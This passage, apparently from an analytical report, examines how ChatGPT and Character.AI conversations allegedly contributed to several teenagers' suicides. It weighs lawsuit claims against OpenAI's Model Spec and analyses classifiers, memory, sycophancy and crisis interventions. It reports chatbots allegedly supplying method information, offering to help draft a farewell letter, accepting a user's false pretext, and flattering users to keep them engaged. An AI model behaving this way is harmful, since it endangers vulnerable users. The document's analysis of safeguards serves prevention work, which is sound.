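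In Adam's case, one note allegedly recorded that he had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". Such a note carries closeness into new chats, but a careful reader would also take it as a warning. If other notes mentioned his suicide attempts, the model had that information in every new chat and still wrote harmful replies.

### Classifiers that score one message at a time

In a long conversation, more of the danger comes from the combination of messages, as it did with Sewell Setzer's last message. A classifier that scores each message separately can miss this, even if it is as accurate on the thousandth message as on the first.

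The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's technology analysed "every message and uploaded image" and gave each one a score. The company's live classifiers may have used more context than the individual message or image.

Scoring each message separately can miss risk that builds up across several messages. Suppose a user sends ten messages in a week, each scored at 30% for self-harm, and the system acts only at 50%. It would do nothing. If each score were an independent probability that the message expressed a real risk, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Real scores are not independent, since a school essay about a sad novel could raise all ten, so the true chance would be lower. But ten such messages should still worry a company more than one.

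This mechanism can't make the model's replies worse. It leaves the model without a backstop when they do get worse.

### More replies, more chances

Accumulated exposure makes long use risky even without erosion.

If every reply had the same 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply would rise from about 2% over 20 replies to 63% over 1,000. A user who sends 325 messages a day, as Adam allegedly did at his busiest, would get 1,000 replies in about three days.

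The calculation treats the replies as independent, which they probably aren't. If one unsafe reply makes the next more likely, fewer users would get an unsafe reply for the same average rate, but those who did would get several.

A constant 0.1% chance of an unsafe reply would not explain what Adam's family alleges. At that rate, the chance of at least one unsafe reply across the 377 messages flagged for self-harm would be about 31%. His lawyers quote or describe at least a dozen harmful replies, which implies a rate of about 3%, some thirty times higher. This figure is rough, since some of those replies answered messages that weren't flagged. Accumulated exposure can explain the harmful replies only if the chance of one was high for messages like his, either from the start or after rising over the months.

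### Research problems and engineering choices

Sycophancy, drift and the pull of earlier concessions are at least partly research problems. All three come from a chatbot's ability to adapt to the person and the conversation, which is also what makes it useful. Lu and colleagues published activation capping in January 2026, after Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey had died, and they describe its use in real products as an open challenge. Newer models still have some of these problems. GPT-5.1 showed no significant rise in sycophancy with a user's history, but in Guo and colleagues' test on the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 kept to "none of the above" 29.5 points less often when the wrong answers came one at a time.

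Developers know how to train a model on long conversations as well as short ones. The main obstacle is the cost of producing and scoring the examples. Developers would also need to test whether the results hold up with real users.

The remaining mechanisms are engineering choices. Because a model retains nothing between replies, the company's software determines what text it reads before each one. The software can drop the oldest messages first, or it can keep a message in which the user mentioned suicide. The company also chooses what the memory feature saves and whether a classifier receives one message at a time or many together.

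Companies have a financial reason to keep context windows small. OpenAI charged outside developers $5 per million tokens for text sent to the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, so a full window of 128,000 tokens cost 64 cents for each reply, and one of 32,000 cost 16 cents. OpenAI's own costs were presumably lower, but the ratio would be similar. A 50-token note of what the user had disclosed would have added only a fortieth of a cent per reply. Cost therefore doesn't explain why the disclosure itself should be lost, although a company would also have to detect it and protect the user's privacy.

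Context windows have grown only modestly for many users. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026), a software vendor's guide, lists 54,000 tokens for ChatGPT's faster models on the Plus plan, or about 360 messages at the length used above. It lists 256,000 tokens for the slower reasoning models.

### What remains unproven about GPT-4o

GPT-4o may have drifted in the same way as the three models Lu and colleagues studied, but outsiders can't check. Measuring its activations requires its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it computes a reply, and OpenAI hasn't released them. Lu and colleagues point out that none of their three models was among the most capable of its time.

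Guo and colleagues, working outside OpenAI, tested an August 2024 version of GPT-4o that OpenAI offered to developers. OpenAI's developer page lists the version used in ChatGPT as a separate product, and the app also added instructions, saved notes and classifiers that the test left out. The test result supports the view that GPT-4o abandoned refusals too easily, but it may not apply to the replies Adam and Amaurie received.

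Only OpenAI's records could show how long GPT-4o's safety-training conversations were and which messages were still in the model's input when it wrote each harmful reply.

If OpenAI still has the model and the complete logs, it could test which of these mechanisms contributed to a harmful reply. It could replay the conversation up to that reply, have the model answer several hundred times, and then repeat this with one thing changed. Restoring a disclosure that had dropped out of the context window would test the effect of that loss. Deleting the model's earlier concessions would test whether they made the next reply less safe, and removing the saved notes would test the effect of memory. If none of these changes made the replies safer, the most likely explanation would be that GPT-4o responded badly to that message wherever it came in a conversation.

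## What did the companies know, and what did they choose, before the deaths?

Many of the warnings the companies had, and some of their choices, are already public, though only OpenAI's records can show why ChatGPT wrote a particular reply. By the time Juliana Peralta, the first of the five teenagers, died in November 2023, newspapers had reported a suicide that followed weeks of conversation with a companion chatbot. The maker of that app had promised to add a help message, but Character.AI still had none. OpenAI had longer to learn from such cases, and its written rules forbade the worst of what ChatGPT allegedly wrote to Adam Raine. The stronger criticism concerns what the company didn't test and what its rules left out.

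### Warnings before each death

The closest precedent was in Belgium, where the newspaper La Libre reported in March 2023 that a man had died by suicide after confiding for six weeks in Eliza, a character on the companion app Chai. Chai's maker told Vice that it was adding a help message beneath risky conversations. Salmani and Lewis, who cite the case, caution that such accounts don't establish what caused a death. But the man used a product much like Character.AI in much the same way Sewell Setzer did, and Character.AI didn't add a crisis message until about 19 months after La Libre's report.

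Two months later the National Eating Disorders Association, an American nonprofit, withdrew a chatbot named Tessa after users reported that it repeatedly recommended weight loss, calorie restriction and frequent weighing. Salmani and Lewis describe Tessa as rule-based, so its failure is weak evidence about language models, but it showed that even a health charity's chatbot could give vulnerable people dangerous advice.

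Regulators and researchers had also warned about companion apps and minors. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people and the lack of an age check. Salmani and Lewis cite a study of Replika by Laestadius and colleagues that identified the risks of emotional dependence and of minors being shown unsolicited sexual content.

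An early warning about long conversations came from Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. Its Bing chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, and in February 2023 journalists published long chats in which it became hostile or declared its love. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and temporarily limited users to five questions per session. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a study, also cited by Salmani and Lewis, in which an automated user got harmful answers on most tasks in fewer than five exchanges. The automated user was trying to get harmful answers, so the study couldn't show how ChatGPT would treat a suicidal teenager, but it was a good reason to test whole conversations.

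The table shows which of the deaths came after each warning.

| Warning | Public from | Character.AI deaths that followed | ChatGPT deaths that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against Replika | February 2023 | Juliana, Sewell | Adam, Amaurie, Mathias |
| Microsoft's limit on Bing chats | February 2023 | Juliana, Sewell | Adam, Amaurie, Mathias |
| Belgian death | March 2023 | Juliana, Sewell | Adam, Amaurie, Mathias |
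| Withdrawal of Tessa | May 2023 | Juliana, Sewell | Adam, Amaurie, Mathias |
| Microsoft researchers' multi-turn study | April 2024 | none | Adam, Amaurie, Mathias |
| Megan Garcia's lawsuit | October 2024 | none | Adam, Amaurie, Mathias |
| OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic update | April 2025 | none | Amaurie, Mathias |

Garcia's lawsuit over Sewell's death was the most direct warning to OpenAI. Newspapers around the world covered it, and Adam first mentioned suicide to ChatGPT that December. OpenAI could answer that it wasn't selling a companion, but it had itself warned that users might form social relationships with ChatGPT. By the time Mathias Habib died, in April 2026, the Raines' lawsuit and OpenAI's statement about long conversations had been public for almost eight months.

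### What ChatGPT had to refuse in 2022

The Raines' lawyers argue in the *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI dismantled its protections in stages. They say OpenAI required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide until May 2024, then told it to keep talking, and in February 2025 removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. OpenAI's own documents support only part of this account.

The earliest document is a set of guidelines that Fortune (2023) dates to July 2022, with later updates. OpenAI gave such guidelines to the human reviewers who rated possible replies during training and published only the portion on political and controversial topics, according to its *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023).

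Under the passage the lawyers quote, the assistant was to answer requests for inappropriate content with "a refusal such as 'I can't answer that'". Inappropriate content included material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". The lawyers conclude that the assistant had to refuse "any discussion of suicide or self-harm". That goes too far, because a teenager who writes that he wants to die isn't asking for material that promotes suicide. The passage doesn't cover him, though the unpublished guidelines might have.

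The lawyers also call these refusals "hard stops", but a user who received one could simply send another message.

OpenAI says it has trained its models to reply supportively since early 2023. If so, it stopped flatly refusing to talk to people in distress more than a year before the lawyers say it did. OpenAI gave this account on the day it was sued. The reviewers' full instructions from 2023 would show who is right.

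### The Model Spec of May 2024

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), published five days before GPT-4o's launch, distinguished between rules, which neither users nor developers could override, and defaults, which they could. One rule was that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". Under a separate default for conversations about mental health, the assistant should give users "a space" to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and provide crisis resources when applicable. It also "should not change or quit the conversation".

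When the lawyers quote this default, they leave out the next sentence, which refers back to the rule against enabling self-harm. Elsewhere they acknowledge the rule but write that OpenAI gave it "only after" instructing ChatGPT to remain in the conversation no matter what, although the rule comes first in the document.

They also write that the Spec "reprogrammed" ChatGPT. OpenAI described it as a first draft, "not yet used" in its current form, although parts of it came from documents already used in training. The Spec therefore can't be the text that produced GPT-4o's behaviour at launch. This weakens the suggestion that OpenAI changed the rule just in time for the new model, but it doesn't clear the company, which may well have been training its models on similar instructions for months.

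### Was self-harm taken off the disallowed list?

OpenAI moved its rule against enabling self-harm but kept the ban. In 2024 the rule was part of a broader one on information hazards, which also covered instructions for weapons. In the 12 February revision of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), self-harm has its own entry under "Take extra care in risky situations", while information hazards are under "Do not generate disallowed content".

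The lawyers infer that OpenAI "no longer treated those subjects as categorically prohibited". That is right about discussing suicide, which the 2024 version had already allowed, but wrong about helping someone die by suicide. The new entry repeats that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and OpenAI gave it "Platform" authority, the same level as its ban on sexual content involving minors. In an example under the entry, a user asks for a method, and OpenAI marks a refusal with crisis resources as correct and a list of methods as a violation. The entry on information hazards, still among the disallowed content, also bars detailed steps for activities that "could harm people".

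The move may have an innocent explanation. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version, had recommended splitting the information hazards rule into separate rules for self-harm and catastrophic risks. It argued that one of the two was much more important to follow precisely and had to be far harder to get around. The split was sensible, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for it.

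The lawyers' case is stronger on tone. The section that now contained the self-harm rule began with an instruction to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm" without being judgemental or prescriptive. A reader could conclude that OpenAI wanted only caution. Some of the guidance on distress also became softer, as this comparison shows.

| Subject | 2022 guidelines, passage in the complaint | May 2024 | February 2025 |
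|---|---|---|---|
| Help with or encouragement of self-harm | Refuse | Must not encourage or enable | Must not encourage or enable |
| Suggesting support | Not covered | Encourage users to seek it | "Gently encourage" them to consider it, when appropriate |
| Crisis resources | Not covered | Provide when applicable | Provide when appropriate, and always advise immediate help if danger is imminent |
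| Leaving the conversation | Not covered | "Should not change or quit" | "Should never change or quit" |

The timing of the revision also limits how much it can explain. ChatGPT allegedly gave Adam information about methods in January 2025, before OpenAI published the revision. The lawyers write that his use "skyrocketed" afterwards, but their daily figures for December and March don't show whether the rise began before or after 12 February, or whether OpenAI had trained the model on the new text by then.

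### Why "never quit" looks like an engagement rule

The lawyers argue that a refusal interrupts a conversation, weakens the user's bond with the chatbot and shortens the time spent on the product, while an instruction never to leave does the opposite. They say many of Adam's chats follow the same sequence: ChatGPT acknowledged the feeling, reassured him, and then asked a question or made an offer that kept him writing. They add that ChatGPT might mention help but was instructed to keep talking anyway.

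The argument plausibly describes the replies, but it lacks evidence about motive. The lawyers quote no OpenAI email, memo or test result that explains the sentence. They introduce the company's alleged internal data on rising mental health conversations with "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but can't yet prove.

OpenAI's examples suggest another purpose, which is to keep people from feeling dismissed when they confide. In the February 2025 guidance, a user says he might kill himself, and OpenAI marks three replies as wrong. One changes the subject because the assistant is uncomfortable. Another offers only cheerful reassurance, much like Hero's replies to Juliana. The third gives a brisk referral without acknowledging what he said.

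The instruction not to leave can be read as ordinary good listening, which clinicians have good reason to teach. The 988 Lifeline advises the public to help someone in crisis by asking directly, being there, helping keep them safe, helping them connect with support, and following up. A person who brings up suicide and is met with an awkward change of subject may not bring it up again.

But listening is only part of that advice. A crisis line volunteer can stay on the phone while a colleague sends help, or call back the next day. In early 2025, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to stay in the conversation, but ChatGPT had no way to bring in another person or contact the user later. The guidance also doesn't distinguish a first disclosure from a fifth hour of talk about dying, or a user who hasn't told anyone from one who is already seeing a therapist. That omission is the fairest criticism of the rule,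 and it holds whatever OpenAI's motive was.

Clinicians don't all agree on what the reply should be. In a September 2025 open letter, which the lawyers cite, a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal disclosure by saying that it isn't human, that it can't provide the support needed, and that the user should contact someone they trust or call 988. That is much closer to handing the user over to other people than to OpenAI's supportive conversation. Whether the chatbot should also end the conversation is a separate question.

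The two instructions, to stay and not to enable self-harm, don't contradict each other on paper, though the lawyers also call them an "unresolvable contradiction". The February 2025 document ranks the rule on self-harm above the mental health guidance, and the assistant is supposed to follow the higher-ranked instruction when the two conflict. If ChatGPT offered to help Adam write a farewell letter, as alleged, it broke the rules. But training doesn't ensure that a model follows written rules. A model often rewarded for warmth and rarely tested on when to stop being agreeable could learn the first much better than the second.

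### Believing the user's reason

OpenAI's instruction to its models to "assume best intentions" may have done more damage. In both versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI also accepted that users might get an answer to a request the assistant would refuse by framing it differently, and gave the example of advice on deterring shoplifters, which a thief could use. In February 2025 it added that this was "not ideal" but that it regarded the result as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior".

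Assuming best intentions is reasonable when a stranger asks a single question, since most people who ask how shoplifters operate aren't planning a theft. It works badly when the person has already said why he wants to know. On 21 March, Adam allegedly gave a false reason after ChatGPT withheld an answer, and ChatGPT accepted it. The passage on best intentions doesn't cover cases where earlier messages contradict the reason a user gives. Eight months after that exchange, OpenAI's lawyers described Adam's conduct as misuse.

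The lawyers overstate this point too. They write that the Spec rushed out for GPT-4o forbade ChatGPT to ask about a user's intent, but that 2024 version told it to ask clarifying questions when a request was markedly unclear. The 2025 version, in a section on illicit behaviour, does forbid asking about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI may not have meant this rule to apply to self-harm, but a model could easily have learned it as a general habit.

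### A week of testing before GPT-4o

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to meet a May launch date. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through a new protocol (reprinted in the Sun Journal). The testing took one week, and a member of the team responsible admitted that it had been "squeezed" (Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch*). The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* quotes an anonymous source as saying, "We basically failed at the process," and reports that employees received invitations to the launch party before the tests began.

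According to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party*, an OpenAI spokesman admitted that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners.

OpenAI's hurry to launch is fairly well documented, but its connection to suicide is not. The protocol covered catastrophic harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the Post's sources didn't claim that OpenAI had shortened its tests for self-harm. The Raines' lawyers go further than the reporting, alleging that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved the launch forward to beat a Google event by one day and personally overruled staff who wanted more time.

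More testing time might not have helped, either. GPT-4o later scored 100% on OpenAI's standard self-harm test, so another month of the same test would presumably have given the same result. OpenAI needed a test that followed a vulnerable user through a long conversation. The Microsoft study came out a month before the launch, which left little time to build such a test, but OpenAI could have built one over the following year.

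OpenAI defended releasing products early as a way to make them safer. On 11 April 2025, the day Adam died, Altman told the TED conference that the company learned by deploying its systems and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low", according to the *First Amended Complaint*. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* had criticised this approach across the industry the year before. Releasing a product exposes failures that laboratory testing would miss, but only if the company watches for them. As far as its August 2025 statement shows, OpenAI had no human reviewers reading conversations about self-harm, which is where this kind of feedback would have come from.

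### Memory as the default

OpenAI turned ChatGPT's memory on by default, and Adam left it on. The company said memory would make the chatbot "more helpful as you chat". The lawyers allege that ChatGPT used the feature to build a "comprehensive psychiatric profile" of him and keep him engaged. They treat memory as part of GPT-4o, but OpenAI had begun testing it three months before that model came out, so the decisions to add memory and to release GPT-4o were at least partly separate.

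Default settings matter most for people who never open the settings, and a 16-year-old is unlikely to decide whether a chatbot should remember what he confides. OpenAI could have turned memory off for teenagers, or kept it on and used it to make replies more cautious after a teenager disclosed thoughts of self-harm. Teenagers who used the chatbot for homework would have lost little if memory were off. Using memory to guide replies would have meant storing sensitive facts about minors, which OpenAI had privacy reasons to avoid.

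### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model aim to please users by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". The company acknowledged that this could raise concerns about mental health and emotional reliance.

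OpenAI's first explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy, reposted on its user forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", such as users' thumbs-up ratings. Its second explanation added that its pre-release checks had not included a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because its other tests and a trial with users looked good. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found the first explanation thin, compared the second to a good engineering report after an outage.

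Two years earlier, in February 2023, OpenAI had warned that taking customisation too far could produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". This makes it hard to excuse the missing test on the grounds that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

Adam died two weeks before the update, so it can't have affected his conversations. The lawyers quote OpenAI's apology as an admission about GPT-4o in general, but they leave out the words "in this update", which come just before the part they quote. The apology isn't evidence that the older version was too agreeable, though the lawyers may still be right about that. According to Willison, the model in ChatGPT had gone through five major updates by early May 2025, and OpenAI used thumbs-up signals more generally.

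Amaurie Lacey died on 2 June. He could have used the withdrawn version for a few days during the "weeks" of dependence his family describes, but this is a guess because his lawyers' summary doesn't give dates. The episode gave OpenAI a clear warning, five weeks before his death, that GPT-4o could reinforce a user's despair. It also showed that the company could replace a model within days. OpenAI promised better training and more safeguards against sycophancy, but it kept GPT-4o as the default until August.

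### Character.AI's choices

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas helped build the chatbot model LaMDA at Google. They left in 2021, after the company declined to release a chatbot to the public, and founded Character.AI. Google's 2022 paper on LaMDA, which they co-authored, cautioned that people might share personal thoughts with a chatbot that imitates a human, even when they know it isn't human. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022.

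Shazeer was open about wanting to move fast. In a 2023 interview with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, later quoted in The New York Times, he said the technology was ready now, not in five years "when we solve all the problems". He also argued that a chatbot friend could be released quickly because making things up was part of the entertainment, while a chatbot doctor would take longer because it mustn't give false information.

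These statements are on the record. Garcia's lawyers infer from them that the founders knowingly put children at risk, but no court has decided that. The argument about friends was poor in any case, because a teenager may be more likely to tell a friend about suicidal thoughts than a doctor. A chatbot friend therefore needs a crisis response at least as much as a chatbot doctor does.

The company chose to admit minors, and both Juliana and Sewell were old enough under its rules. Because it didn't check ages, it couldn't reliably give teenagers a more cautious version, and it announced a separate model for them only in December 2024.

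The company also let users create characters that posed as therapists. In January 2024, about eight weeks before Sewell died, the BBC reported that 475 characters had names containing words such as "therapist" or "psychologist". One, called Psychologist, had received 78 million messages. Character.AI told the BBC that people mostly used the service for entertainment, and each chat carried a notice that everything the characters said was made up.

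Garcia alleges that the company designed its product to pass itself off as a licensed psychotherapist, and that Sewell used characters of this kind. The BBC's count shows that such characters existed and were popular, but not that the company designed them. Users wrote most characters' descriptions, and a user may have meant Psychologist as a joke or as a comfort. But the company's model produced every reply, and the company decided which characters to keep. Until October 2024, someone who told any of these characters about suicidal thoughts would have seen no fixed message with a crisis line.

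## Which existing measures could have interrupted these conversations?

Companies already used most of the measures that could have interrupted these conversations, though often in other products or against other harms. A fixed crisis message might have mattered most for Juliana Peralta and Sewell Setzer, who used Character.AI before it had one. Adam Raine received dozens of referrals to a crisis line, so he needed a safeguard that responded to warning signs accumulating over weeks and brought in another person. The evidence for all these measures is thin, mostly concerns distress rather than deaths, and can't show that any of these teenagers would have lived.

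### A fixed crisis message

A fixed crisis message is text that a company writes in advance and its app displays when a classifier or a list of phrases detects talk of suicide. Because the model doesn't write the message, it doesn't weaken if the model's safety training erodes. Search engines have offered crisis numbers for more than a decade, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a guide for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. Anthropic's Claude has a similar banner, triggered by a classifier.

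Such a message is useful only if people contact the crisis service and the service helps them. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, covers nine studies of telephone lifelines, all of which found less suicidal distress after the call. Several of them compared callers' scores before and after the call, which can't rule out that some callers would have calmed down anyway. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) points out that crisis lines also aim to lower the risk of suicide and connect callers with further care, and a better score at the end of a call doesn't show that they achieve either.

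It is less clear how many people contact a service because an app showed them its number. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that uses simple if-then rules to address whatever is stopping someone from using a crisis service. A chatbot could do the same by asking why the user doesn't want to call and offering a text line to someone who dreads phone calls.

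The tone of the referral also matters. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* reports interviews with 15 users of online mental health programmes, 11 of whom had received emergency numbers through the programme. One found the numbers useful on bad nights, and another thought they read like "boilerplate". People who liked the programme tended to like the referral too. A chatbot that a teenager trusts might therefore be quite good at persuading them to call, if it did more than repeat a number.

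Juliana allegedly told her app almost daily that she was thinking of harming herself, so a fixed message would have appeared many times. But Adam's lawyers count 74 referrals to the crisis line, so a banner would have repeated what he had already read. Saltz and Leibowicz note that clinicians don't regard "call 988" as a safety plan, which is a list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact that someone writes with a helper.

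### Refusing a request or ending the chat

The Raines' lawyers argue that OpenAI could already stop dangerous conversations, because it stopped requests for copyrighted text. The *First Amended Complaint* gives the example of a user who asks for the full text of a recent book and gets a refusal that cites copyright. ChatGPT also declined to make Adam a picture of a famous person.

The comparison is weaker evidence than the lawyers claim. They write that ChatGPT "will refuse these requests and stop the conversation", but both examples show only a refusal, and the user could have sent another message. ChatGPT also refused some of Adam's dangerous requests, at least at first. The lawyers cite a June 2025 hearing in which OpenAI explained that its models learn through training when to withhold an answer. If so, the copyright refusals depended on the same kind of training that allegedly failed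 to protect Adam. The claim that OpenAI "chose not to deploy" its blocking tools for self-harm is also not quite right, since OpenAI says its classifiers blocked some such replies and all images of self-harm. The comparison does support the narrower complaint that a company whose chatbot could reliably refuse requests for a novel's text should have made sure it could also refuse dangerous requests like Adam's.

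Ending a chat is technically easy because the app only has to close the text box, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot did when users reached its session limit in 2023. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, Google's published policy is for Gemini to show crisis resources and not continue the conversation when a message very probably concerns suicide or self-harm. In September 2025 Meta said it was blocking its chatbots from discussing suicide with teenagers and directing those users to expert resources instead (DRG News, 2025).

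Clinicians disagree about whether this helps. In the open letter of September 2025, clinicians asked for ChatGPT to direct users to other people after any disclosure. One reason to do so quickly is that hours of sympathetic talk can deepen a crisis. Saltz and Leibowicz write that a skilled therapist accepts a patient's pain but also gently challenges distorted thinking, such as the belief that one is a burden. A sycophantic chatbot only accepts the pain. The technology newsletter Platformer noted that even a reply OpenAI published as a model of good behaviour, to a user who preferred chatbots to people, ended by asking what made the chatbot easier to talk to.

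Others think an abrupt refusal is dangerous. Saltz and Leibowicz write that cutting off someone in crisis may amount to abandoning them. By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment, and some avoid helplines because they fear being hospitalized against their will. McBain and his RAND colleagues, whom Saltz and Leibowicz quote, call the "hard stop" followed by a hotline number a possible missed opportunity. Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, argue that the threat of lawsuits could push companies toward replies that shut down disclosure and leave users worse off.

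Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) collects several accounts from users who say that long conversations helped them. One man wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had helped him forgive himself and stop thinking of himself as "morally broken". An anonymous software engineer wrote that she had sent the chatbot her suicide letter and that it saved her life. These accounts deserve weight, but only survivors can write them, so their bias is the opposite of the lawsuits'. A therapist writing for BACP, the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, worries that chatbots have become the "first and only point of contact" for people in crisis, which is as much a reason to improve the replies as to shorten the conversations.

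Much of the disagreement disappears if refusing a request is kept separate from ending contact with the person. In its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* (17 September 2025), the Jed Foundation, a youth suicide-prevention charity, asks chatbots to refuse information about methods "every time", including in role-play and hypothetical questions, but to stay in contact with the user. It criticises platforms for abandoning users or shutting them out, and asks for a "warm hand-off", in which one helper connects a person directly to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz report that research on adolescents with depression and anxiety found warm hand-offs significantly more effective than electronic referrals. Dr Whiteside similarly argues in Psychiatric Times (2025) that chatbots should act "less like 'therapists' and more like bridges".

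A hand-off can happen by chat instead of by phone. *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking* (Baldofski, Kohls and colleagues, 2023) examines krisenchat, a German service that counsels young people by instant message. A chatbot company could connect users to a similar service from within the app, if the service had enough staff.

The most defensible practice is probably for chatbots to refuse dangerous information every time, keep talking long enough to bring in a person, and avoid hours of open-ended discussion of death. This is a judgement, since no published trial appears to compare these approaches with suicidal chatbot users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated the same replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. On 27 March, ChatGPT allegedly asked Adam not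 to leave a sign that he hoped someone would find. If the app had ended the chat earlier that day, he would not have received that request, but he would also have missed its first warning that he was in medical danger.

### What a count of flags would have caught

A company can also add up warning signs across a conversation. To do this, it must store each message's classifier score with a date and set a rule for when to act. Online platforms commonly use the same technique when they count violations before suspending an account, but it is harder to use here because a suicidal user's scores are sensitive health information.

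Adam's scores allow a rough test. They most likely come from the public version of OpenAI's classifier, so the test assumes that its live system would have scored his messages similarly. Adam sent 23 messages that scored above 90%, so a rule that acted on any single message above that threshold would have fired up to 23 times, without having to count flagged messages. With a 50% threshold, it would have fired up to 181 times.

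A rule with a 90% threshold would still have missed 354 of the 377 flagged messages (94%). The lawyers don't give dates for the 23 messages that met the threshold, so the rule might first have been triggered in December or not until April.

A rule that acted after ten flags in one week, whatever their scores, could have caught the rise earlier. It would not have triggered in December, when Adam's messages drew two or three flags a week. If the rate then climbed steadily from the start of January to 20 a week by 11 April, the rule would have triggered around 12 February, more than five weeks before the first alleged suicide attempt. A steeper climb, enough to produce all 377 flags, would have triggered it in mid-January. But if most of the flags came in late March, it might not have triggered until the week of that attempt.

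Adam's last photograph scored 0%, so it would not have triggered either rule. An alert could cover such cases if it changed how the system treats everything that follows. After ten flags in a week, for example, the app could keep the account in a cautious mode until a trained person had reviewed it. The model would then have been under stricter instructions when Adam sent the photograph, regardless of its score. The same approach would help with messages that look harmless on their own, such as Sewell's last message or Mathias Habib's request for help scheduling a post.

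Flags can't help people who don't disclose anything. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* cites a literature review in which about half of those who died by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the week or month before. Dr Galynker, who directs a suicide prevention laboratory at Mount Sinai in New York, told an interviewer that it was "absurd" to rely on mentally ill people to state their intent. This objection is weaker here because Adam, Sewell and Juliana allegedly told a chatbot of their suicidal intent repeatedly.

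### How many alerts would be wrong?

The main argument against acting on flags is that most users aren't suicidal, so even an accurate system would raise many false alarms.

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It called these initial estimates and cautioned that small differences in measurement can change them a good deal because such conversations are so rare. Platformer reports that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, but that figure covers a whole year and includes people with no plan, and most of those people may never have mentioned these thoughts to a chatbot.

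ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to a figure from Sam Altman reported by the patient-safety site PSL Hub. A share of 0.15% is 1.2 million people. A system that detected 90% of them would miss 120,000 people a week. The table shows its other results at three false-alarm rates, each applied to the remaining 798.8 million users. The last column assumes that reviewers spend five minutes on each alert and work 35 hours a week.

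| Share of other users flagged by mistake | Right alerts per week | Wrong alerts per week | Share of alerts that are right | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.08 million | 8.0 million | 12% | about 21,600 |
| 0.1% | 1.08 million | 0.8 million | 57% | about 4,500 |
| 0.01% | 1.08 million | 0.08 million | 93% | about 2,800 |

The 90% and the false-alarm rates are assumptions, since OpenAI hasn't published these figures for its live system. The result also depends on the 0.15% share. If the true share were half that, the number of correct alerts would halve and the number of false ones would hardly change, so at a 1% false-alarm rate only about 6% of alerts would be correct.

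The table also counts users, whereas a classifier scores individual messages. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary messages, independently of one another, someone who sent 50 in a week would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep false alarms to 1% of such users a week, it could wrongly flag only about one message in 5,000. This target would be easier to meet if the system acted only after several flags.

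OpenAI acknowledged the same trade-off. In a footnote, it compared its system to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It wrote that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

How many false alarms a company should tolerate depends on what an alert does. If the app shows a hotline number to eight million people who don't need it, most of them lose a few seconds and some might be annoyed, though too many such messages could teach users to ignore them. If the company phones a parent, a wrong alert could frighten a family and expose a private conversation, and the teenager might never confide in anyone again. A wrong call to the police could be worse. Even a correct alert doesn't mean the person is about to die. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder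 of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that only three or four in every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years.

So a company could sensibly show a crisis message at a low threshold and contact another person only at a much higher one. A second check, such as having a stronger model read the whole conversation behind each alert, would help with the higher threshold. If that check confirmed 90% of the correct alerts and 5% of the false ones, the 1% row would shrink to about 970,000 correct alerts and 400,000 false ones.

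### Handing the chat to a stricter model

A chatbot's model retains nothing between replies, so the app can send the next message and the conversation so far to a different model without making the user start again. By October 2025, OpenAI was rerouting sensitive conversations from some models to safer ones.

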